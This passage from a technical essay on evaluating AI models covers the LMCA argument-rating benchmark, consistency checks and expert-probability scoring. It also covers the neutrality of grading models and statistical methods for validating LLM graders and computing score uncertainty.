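Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) on that assumption. It contains 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. A model rates the arguments, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

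*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an earlier version. Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. The position text tries to refute this view with two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

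One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The objection fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is an ordinary fact. Another objection is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on both ratings without settling whether facts can ever establish a moral conclusion.

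The rubric scores an argument against a position on seven scales from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the argument attacks, and strength is how far the argument refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the argument refutes, so a score of 0.5 on both gives an estimate of about a quarter. An appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, adds nothing to strength. The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue and overall quality.

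#### Do experts agree about arguments?

To test this, four to six people rated the same 52 arguments separately, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for a substantive reason, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.08 to 0.13, where 0 is perfect agreement. Afterward they ranged from 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's average distance was 0.17. The comparison slightly favors the people, because the group average includes their own ratings.

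Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Only three remained large after discussion. Raters who disagreed about whether one argument's conclusion was true still came to agree closely about the argument's strength. This supports the approach, but the test was small, and four of the six raters co-wrote the paper.

#### The latest scores

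According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every argument 0.2 too high therefore doesn't lower a model's score. Scoring by average error would instead reward cautious ratings close to the average. On the earlier version of LMCA, only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a program that gave every argument the average rating.

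Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with ideal judgment would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain noise. LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. DTBench and a consistency test called ACCoRD make up 20% each, and both have a ceiling of about 100. The ceiling for the index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Its LMCA score must have been at least about 56, because it would have needed that much to reach 73.6 even with scores of 100 on the other two tests. Scores had risen roughly steadily since late 2024, and newer models may have scored higher. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement on that test. The index's developers work at Anthropic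 and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

#### How raters and topics change the score

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The totals imply that at least 782 arguments, more than half, have only one rating. A model can do well on most of those only by agreeing with Cooper. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) relies on one person even more, scoring models by their distance from a single rater's ratings on 747 LMCA arguments.

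One position text argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, moving households if necessary. One objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave the objection overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The table shows how two invented models, X and Y, would score if X rated the objection 0.2 and Y rated it 0.6.

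| Whose rating is the standard | X's error | Y's error | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld (0.13) | 0.07 | 0.47 | X |
| Nguyen (0.40) | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |
| Cooper (0.45) | 0.25 | 0.15 | Y |
| Kastner (0.70) | 0.50 | 0.10 | Y |
| Average of the four (0.42) | 0.22 | 0.18 | Y |

On another argument, about whether poverty limits freedom, Cooper gave 0.35 and the other three raters gave between 0.70 and 0.78. A model that sided with the majority would lose marks if it were graded against Cooper's rating alone. Disagreements this large were rare among these raters. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

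The choice of arguments also affects the score. In the earlier version, model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, while long arguments by the researchers were almost always strong. Suppose two such groups each supply half the arguments, with average ratings of 0.2 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 within each. A program that recognized only the writing style and gave every argument its group's average rating would score about 51.

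The mix of topics can have the same effect if most of the arguments on one topic are weak. It also affects how models compare, since a model that judges decision theory well and politics badly will do better on a set with more decision theory. Evaluators should therefore report the correlation separately for each topic and each source of arguments.

The checking process may also favor some models. Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This catches mistakes, but not ones the models also made.

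#### From rating arguments to grading answers

LMCA tests how well a model judges other people's arguments. To grade a new argument, Cooper and colleagues give a grading model the rubric and the rated arguments against the same position. They report that the resulting ratings are fairly accurate. An evaluator could grade an open-ended answer this way by splitting it into separate arguments, but would need rated examples for every question, and people took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short argument.

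Reasoning benchmarks can also end up measuring how well models follow a format. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which models must apply a moral principle and set out the steps to a verdict. Twelve leading models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the framing of the task.

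### Checking consistency

Some combinations of answers can't all be right, even when nobody knows which of them is wrong. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) looks for these combinations in the probabilities and preferences that models report. For example, one copy of a model estimates the probability of A, and another copy estimates the probability that A and B are both true. Whenever both are true, A is true, so

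$$P(A) \geq P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to "AI will halve the number of lawyers by 2050" and a 40% probability to that claim and "lawyers' pay will rise by 2050" both being true. The model has made a mistake, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is on its own. The test can't show which number is wrong.

ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 of these rules in 18 types. Models wrote them and software checked them. Cooper and colleagues also reviewed and approved 567, and only those count toward the index.

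A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. A model that gives "the Earth is flat" a probability of 99% and "the Earth and the Moon are both flat" 98% satisfies the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, and so does a model that answers 50% to everything. Requiring the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" to add up to the probability of A would catch the second model, because its answers add up to 100% instead of 50%. But a model with a coherent set of false beliefs could satisfy every rule.

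*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, a study of models available in 2023, found little correlation between accuracy and consistency. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes another kind of check, in which a model writes something to meet a criterion and then judges whether it does. A model that misunderstood what a circular argument is could pass by writing an ordinary argument and calling it circular.

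Consistency tests are therefore better at exposing bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning. They are useful on contested questions because they don't penalize unusual values. A system can rank freedom above participation or the reverse, as long as it doesn't change its ranking when the evaluator asks "Should people be free not to vote?" instead of "Should voting be compulsory?"

### Measuring distance from an expert's probability

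Deep Research Bench, the set of web research tasks by Bosse and colleagues, includes 12 claims that an agent must investigate and give a probability of being true. One is that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search. If the agent's probability is $a$ and the human analysts' is $h$, the score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|a-h|}{\max(h,\ 1-h)}$$

The denominator is the largest distance possible, so the worst possible answer scores 0 and an exact match scores 1.

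If the expert says 0.7 and the system says 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. If the expert overlooked a reliable study and the full evidence supports 0.9, the system has judged the claim better than the expert but loses 29% of the marks, the same as a system that answers 0.5. A system that repeats the expert's error gets full marks. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent better than their analysts could score lower than a worse one.

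The ranking depends on which expert supplies the probability:

| Expert's probability | System that says 0.5 | System that says 0.7 | System that says 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

With only 12 claims, one expert can noticeably change an average. If an expert who gives 0.5 replaces one who gives 0.7 on a single claim, the score of the system that gives 0.9 drops from 0.71 to 0.20 on that claim, and its average over all 12 falls by about 4 points. Experts may also read the same claim differently. The energy claim doesn't specify whether to count queries from other software, or which region and period to consider.

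The choice of topics affects how well hedging scores. A system that always answers 0.5 never scores below 0.5. If the experts' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would average 0.69 without doing any research. It would score higher on topics where experts are unsure and lower on topics they consider nearly settled. Evaluators should report the score of this constant answer alongside the systems' scores.

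About 40% of the tasks in Deep Research Bench came from FutureSearch's work for clients. The developers invented another 35%, choosing questions they found interesting and, with one exception about Pokémon, representative of real research. The scores are therefore most informative about subjects that interest one firm and its clients.

Averaging several experts' probabilities would reduce the effect of any one expert's mistake. If one expert says 0.7 and another says 0.9, the average is 0.8, and a system that answers 0.7 or 0.9 scores 0.88. Another option is to give full marks to any probability within the experts' range, but that would hide differences between systems when the range is wide.

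To grade predictions, the evaluator can include some that will soon be resolved and score the systems against the outcomes. A common measure is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a claim turns out to be true, a system that said 0.9 has an error of 0.01, and an expert who said 0.7 has an error of 0.09. One outcome proves little, but over hundreds of claims the better forecaster will usually have the smaller average error. The same record shows whether the experts are good enough to serve as the standard for questions about 2050, but it can't settle questions about values.

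### Asking for fair coverage

A system can set out the main positions on a contested question without choosing between them. For compulsory voting, a rubric could award points for giving the best argument on each side, citing accurate evidence, and explaining that the disagreement is partly about how much freedom matters. Supporters of each side should check that the rubric describes their view in terms they accept.

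Fair coverage doesn't have to be equal, and a fixed number of arguments per side, as in LiveResearchBench, can misrepresent the evidence. When one side rests on a factual error, giving both sides equal coverage misleads the reader.

#### Do grading models stay neutral?

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested grading models on about 900 questions with two defensible answers. The questions come from ten datasets and include moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste. Where the datasets recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer.

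Five models each took several roles, and the researchers measured how often they stayed neutral:

- **Answering:** the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- **Comparing:** the model chose between two short answers defending opposite sides, or declared a tie.
- **Scoring:** the model gave each of those answers a separate mark from 0 to 10, and equal marks counted as neutral.
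- **Judging a debate:** the model read three rounds of argument between two copies of a model, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

The five models were generally most neutral when answering questions, and all became less neutral when comparing two answers. When they scored the answers separately, they became less neutral on controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems, but more neutral on ambiguous inferences from short stories. Debate reduced neutrality in most categories. Studies conflict on whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary infections, but the models tended to answer no when acting as judges.

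A judge that prefers one answer isn't necessarily biased toward its side, because that answer may be better argued. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges gave priority to reasoning and presentation. The neutral answers also depended on the prompt, as GPT-4o often picked a side when it had no explicit neutral option. The five models were small or date from 2024 or earlier, so newer graders may behave differently.

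Equal marks can also be mistaken for neutrality. When the researchers replaced the short answers with a bare "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low marks because there was nothing to grade.

An evaluator can test a grader more directly with pairs of answers that defend opposite sides and that experts from both sides consider equally strong. Over many pairs, the average marks for the two sides should be close. A grader that gives every answer the same mark would also pass this test, so the evaluator then removes the best evidence from one answer in each pair. That answer's mark should fall, and by about the same amount whichever side it defends.

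Even with a neutral grader, someone must decide which questions deserve a neutral answer. The benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question is open. They note that developers may want a model to take a clear position on some disputed matters, such as whether drinking alcohol is legal, where the law differs between countries. Evaluators should record whether they treated the disagreement over each question as one of values, evidence or error, so that others can challenge the decision and regrade the answers.

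## Testing the grader and computing uncertainty

A system's score can be wrong because the grader makes mistakes or because the evaluation has too few questions. Evaluators can measure both kinds of error, starting with the grader's mistakes because adding more questions may not remove them.

### Comparing the grader with experts

The basic test is to compare the grader's marks with experts' marks on real answers:

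1. Draw a random sample of answers from each system.
2. Have two experts mark every answer separately. Hide the system's name, the grader's verdict and the other expert's marks.
3. Measure how well the experts agree, then have them discuss their disagreements and settle on a final mark.
4. Run the grader on the same answers, with the model version, prompt and settings that the evaluation will use.
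5. Compare the grader's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.
6. Grade some control answers that should clearly get high or low marks.
7. Grade everything at least twice more to see how much the marks change.

Hiding the grader's verdict from human labelers matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they can see. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict, which the paper lists as a weakness. If the evaluator rewrites the grader's prompt after seeing the results, the new prompt needs testing on a fresh sample, because the old sample influenced the rewrite.

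DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose keeping a grader if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. They haven't yet tried this step. The rule is easy to pass with a small sample, because the margins of error are too wide to reveal most differences. A safer rule sets in advance how far the grader's agreement may fall below the experts', and requires enough answers to rule out a larger gap.

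Control answers cost little and can expose serious faults:

| Control answer | Expected mark | What a surprising mark suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Zero | The software handles missing answers wrongly |
| A good answer to a different question | Close to zero | The grader rewards good writing regardless of content |
| The question, reworded | Close to zero | The grader rewards familiar words |
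| An expert's answer | Close to full marks | The rubric or the grader is too strict |
| Another expert's answer that takes a different approach | Close to full marks | The grader accepts only one approach |

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, used controls like these for 81 German law cases. Their graders gave 100 points to the official solutions and zero to solutions to the wrong case and copies of the case facts. But the official solutions were an easy test because the graders used them as the reference. An independent expert's solution would have been a harder test.

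### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. It can be high when nearly all the answers are good, even if the grader misses most of the bad ones. Suppose the experts and the grader mark 100 answers:

| | Grader: good | Grader: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: good | 88 | 5 |
| Experts: bad | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but the grader catches only two of the seven bad ones.

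Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned marks at random in their usual proportions. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If half the answers had been bad and the grader had made five mistakes of each kind, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

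Kappa also depends on the proportion of good answers. A grader that correctly marks 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.70 if half the answers are good and 0.39 if 95% are. Evaluators should therefore report a grader's accuracy on good and bad answers separately, alongside kappa.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation comes from real differences between answers:

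$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The three variances come from differences between answers ($\sigma_a^2$), differences in graders' leniency ($\sigma_g^2$) and everything left over ($\sigma_e^2$). If an expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and the grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.77 because the grader scores every answer two points too high.

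The same measure can compare a grader's repeated scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a typical single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the grader scores two answers once each, a one-point difference is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

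### How 21 grading models performed

In a June 2026 study of about 541,000 judgments, Norman and colleagues tested 21 grading models for position bias and compared their verdicts with human labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies or called a tie, raw agreement with the human labels ranged from 79% to 85%. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, 34 to 41 points lower.

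Chance doesn't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. With three equally likely verdicts, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Norman and colleagues excluded replies that people called tied from raw agreement but apparently included them in kappa, so the low kappas probably also reflect how badly the models handled ties. The gap is still a good reason to distrust a single agreement figure.

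A grader's results on one benchmark were also a poor predictor of its results on another. The table adds JudgeBench, where one reply in each pair is objectively correct.

| Grader | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
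| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 | 87% | 0.72 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. An evaluator should test the grader on the kind of answers it will mark, instead of relying on a published ranking.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of paired answers, repeating each judgment at least three times and testing on two different kinds of benchmark. Each repeat needs a fresh response from the grader. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that software between him and the models had answered 99.8% of his repeated requests with stored copies, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

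### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Experts disagree with each other, so even a perfect grader wouldn't match their scores exactly. Evaluators call the best achievable result the noise ceiling. If $r$ is the reliability of an expert's scores (the share of their variation that reflects real differences between answers), the highest expected correlation with those scores is $\sqrt{r}$. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80. Averaging the scores of two such experts raises the reliability to 0.78 and the ceiling to 0.88.

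A grader can agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another. Yang and colleagues estimated a human kappa of 0.92 on PandaLM, where the best model reached 0.75 and so had clear room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, a set of technical answers, the human kappa was 0.56 and the best model reached 0.62. A model that beats an individual expert there can still make mistakes, because the human kappa reflects each person's own errors.

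#### When examiners read a rubric differently

The Thai bar-exam study shows why one ceiling for a whole benchmark can mislead. Three examiners and three leading models marked the same 15 answers, using the same question, rules and official answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with several graders and numerical scores. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

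Nearly all the difference came from one question about a company director's authority. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the director question, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decided it, and the rules didn't cover that case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

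The researchers then tested 26 models on the same answers. On the disputed ones, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, three fell between the two readings, and one came close to the strict examiner but did not match her consistently. If an evaluator chose the grader that agreed best with the examiners' average, the benchmark's scores would not reflect the strict reading, even though the rules allowed it. It is better to decide which reading applies and write it into the rubric, or to report scores under both readings.

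The sample is so small that the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha, the range of values consistent with the data, runs from −0.09 to 0.71. With an interval that wide, almost any grader could claim to be indistinguishable from these examiners. But larger studies also find wide disagreement among examiners. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study of German law exams in which the harshest and most generous marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

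#### Why agreement among models proves little

Models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a fast grader that returns probabilities instead of text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On all seven sets of answers with graded levels, the models agreed with one another more than with people.

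Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated how often giving every reply the same mark would match the human label. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, this constant guess matched 60% of the time, while the three language models matched between 39% and 55% of the time. Evaluators should report this baseline, since a grader that cannot beat it adds nothing to the accuracy of the marks.

### Replacing the grading model

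As the TREC evaluations showed, a new grader can change the scores, and it isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human judgments. They compared each model with the next larger or newer one, making 18 comparisons in all. Only two gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, both from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest.

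Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that an upgrade can make a grader useless for one task while it still works for another. They had old and new versions of three models score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of its top 30% differed from the previous version's. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal and still separated good from bad answers when grading code reviews.

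Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of answers before switching versions. The result determines what to do:

| What changed | What the scores look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | All scores shift, and the order stays about the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Answers trade places more than they do when the old version grades them twice | Have the new version grade every system's answers |
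| Ability to distinguish answers | Most answers get the same score | Don't use the new version for this task |

Upgrading the grader can also be fairly harmless. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol changed the scores but largely preserved the main ranking. Researchers should still report the exact grader version with each score, and they shouldn't put scores from different versions in the same table unless someone has checked that they are comparable.

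### How grading errors distort scores

Suppose the grader correctly marks 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. System A gives good answers to 60% of questions. The grader accepts 90% of those answers and 20% of the bad ones, so A's score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. System B gives good answers to 50% of questions, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. The measured gap is 7 points, although the true gap is 10.

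With this grader, a system that answered every question well would score 90%, the benchmark's noise ceiling, and one that answered every question badly would score 20%. Systems that answer fewer than two-thirds of the questions well score too high, and those that answer more than two-thirds well score too low.

#### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows the error rates, a formula from 1978 recovers the true rate:

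$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed score, $q_1$ is the share of good answers the grader marks correctly, and $q_0$ is the share of bad answers it marks correctly. For system A, the formula gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%. For B, it gives 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%.

Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample that experts have marked adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected score:

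$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The grader marks $n$ answers, and experts mark a separate sample containing $m_0$ bad answers and $m_1$ good ones. If the grader marks 1,000 of A's answers and the experts' sample has 100 bad and 100 good answers, the corrected score is 60% plus or minus 8 points. Without the correction, the interval would be plus or minus 3 points, but centered on the wrong score. Having the grader mark millions more answers would narrow the corrected interval only to plus or minus 6.7 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the experts' sample.

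That sample needs enough answers of both kinds, good and bad. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels of one kind for a set of films, and three of the four corrected scores came out below zero. When a system gives few bad answers, the evaluator can keep drawing answers at random until the experts have found enough bad ones.

Open-ended answers often earn partial credit, so a different correction is useful. The evaluator starts with the experts' average score on a sample of the answers, adds the grader's average on all the answers, and subtracts the grader's average on the sample. If the experts average 6.3 out of 10 on the sample, and the grader averages 6.9 on the sample and 6.8 overall, the corrected score is 6.3 + 6.8 − 6.9 = 6.2.

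#### When the grader favors one system

The example above gives both systems the same error rates. Suppose instead that B writes more persuasively, so its bad answers pass 30% of the time rather than 20%. B now scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, and A's lead shrinks to 2 points. The next table shows the result of correcting both scores with A's error rates.

| Share of B's bad answers that pass | A's score | B's score | A's lead | A's lead after correcting both with A's error rates | True lead |
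|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 55% | 7 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 30% | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| 40% | 62% | 65% | −3 points | −4 points | 10 points |

In the last row, the worse system appears to be ahead, and the correction widens its false lead. Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders instead put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Using the same correction for both systems widened these gaps to 33 and 22 points.

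Estimating separate error rates for each system fixes the bias but makes the comparison less precise. In the example with systems A and B, using 100 good and 100 bad answers from each system gives the 10-point lead a margin of error of about 11 points. In Fiedler's biology case, the intervals from this method were too wide to be useful. The method that adjusts the experts' average did better and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

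Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each system. A value of 1 means the grader makes no mistakes, and 0 means it accepts good and bad answers equally often. In the biology case, one grader's value was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Because the correction divides by this number, a value near zero magnifies errors in the estimates, and the evaluator then needs a better grader or more expert marking.

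### How many questions an evaluation needs

Even with perfect grading, a different set of questions would give a different score. When two systems answer the same questions, the most precise comparison uses the difference between their scores on each question. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of questions, the 95% interval is

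$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With scores from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and 50 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.3 / √50, or about 0.08. If one system leads by 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.14, so the data are consistent with no difference. Reducing the margin to 0.05 requires (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)², or 139 questions.

With a margin of error of 0.05, a true lead of 0.05 would go undetected about half the time because the measured lead would be too small to rule out zero. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 283 questions.

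Using the difference on each question narrows the margin because systems tend to score low on the same questions. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.3. If an evaluator instead compares the two averages as though they came from unrelated questions, the margin with 50 questions rises from 0.08 to 0.12, and reaching a margin of 0.05 takes 277 questions instead of 139.

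Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the shared passages. Five open-ended questions that depend on the same few studies have the same problem, so the evaluator should treat them as one group when calculating the interval. Such oversights may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that reported standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

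Comparing many systems also raises the risk of false positives. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold. Evaluators should use a stricter threshold when they test many pairs.

### Variation from questions, repeated runs and graders

Asking more questions, repeating the grading and adding graders reduce different parts of the error. For the difference between two systems' average scores, a simplified formula is

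$$\text{variance} = \frac{a}{n_q} + \frac{b}{n_g} + \frac{c}{n_q\,n_g\,n_r}$$

Each of the $n_g$ graders grades every answer to the $n_q$ questions $n_r$ times. The value $a$ measures how much the gap between the systems varies from question to question, $b$ how much graders differ in which system they favor, and $c$ how much a grader's marks change when it grades the same answer again.

Suppose $a$ is 0.08, $b$ is 0.0008 and $c$ is 0.01. With this $b$, a typical grader favors one of the systems by about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

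| Questions | Graders | Gradings per answer | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.084 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 0.037 |

Repeating the grading ten times barely helps. Going from 500 to 5,000 questions also helps little with a single grader, because the grader's preference for one system stays the same. Adding three graders while keeping the 500 questions helps more than adding 4,500 questions.

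Anand measured these sources of variation using 350,000 judgments by nine graders on four sets of questions. With one grader and the benchmarks' usual number of questions, the smallest detectable difference between systems was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The median of 60 improvements he collected from published papers was 0.28. When he used only the six current-generation graders, reliability could pass the conventional threshold of 0.8 on three of the four sets with enough questions. On MT-Bench, a single grader could not quite reach that threshold, however many questions he used.

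When graders compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer, their preferences for particular systems almost disappeared, and one grader was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders. Scoring with a general rubric required 18 graders, while scoring with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, required 3.

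Using several graders works best when their biases differ. If all of them favor long answers, averaging their marks leaves that bias in place, and only the comparison with experts can reveal it. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so several versions of one model provide less independent evidence than the same number of models from different families.

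A grader's overall generosity shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to differences in graders' generosity, which matter most when comparing scores from different graders.

A system's answers also vary from run to run, so evaluators can have each system answer every question several times. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong marks and questions spread evenly from impossible to easy, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Adding more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Evaluators should base the intervals on the number of questions rather than the number of answers, since four answers to one question aren't independent evidence.

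Published results often omit these details. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

### More questions don't remove selection bias

More questions narrow these intervals without making the questions more representative. In the earlier example, two equally good systems scored 40% and 70% on a new run of the questions kept by the failure filter. The 95% interval for the gap is 30 ± 8 points with 300 questions and 30 ± 0.8 points with 30,000 questions from the same filter. Both intervals exclude the true gap in the pool, which is zero.
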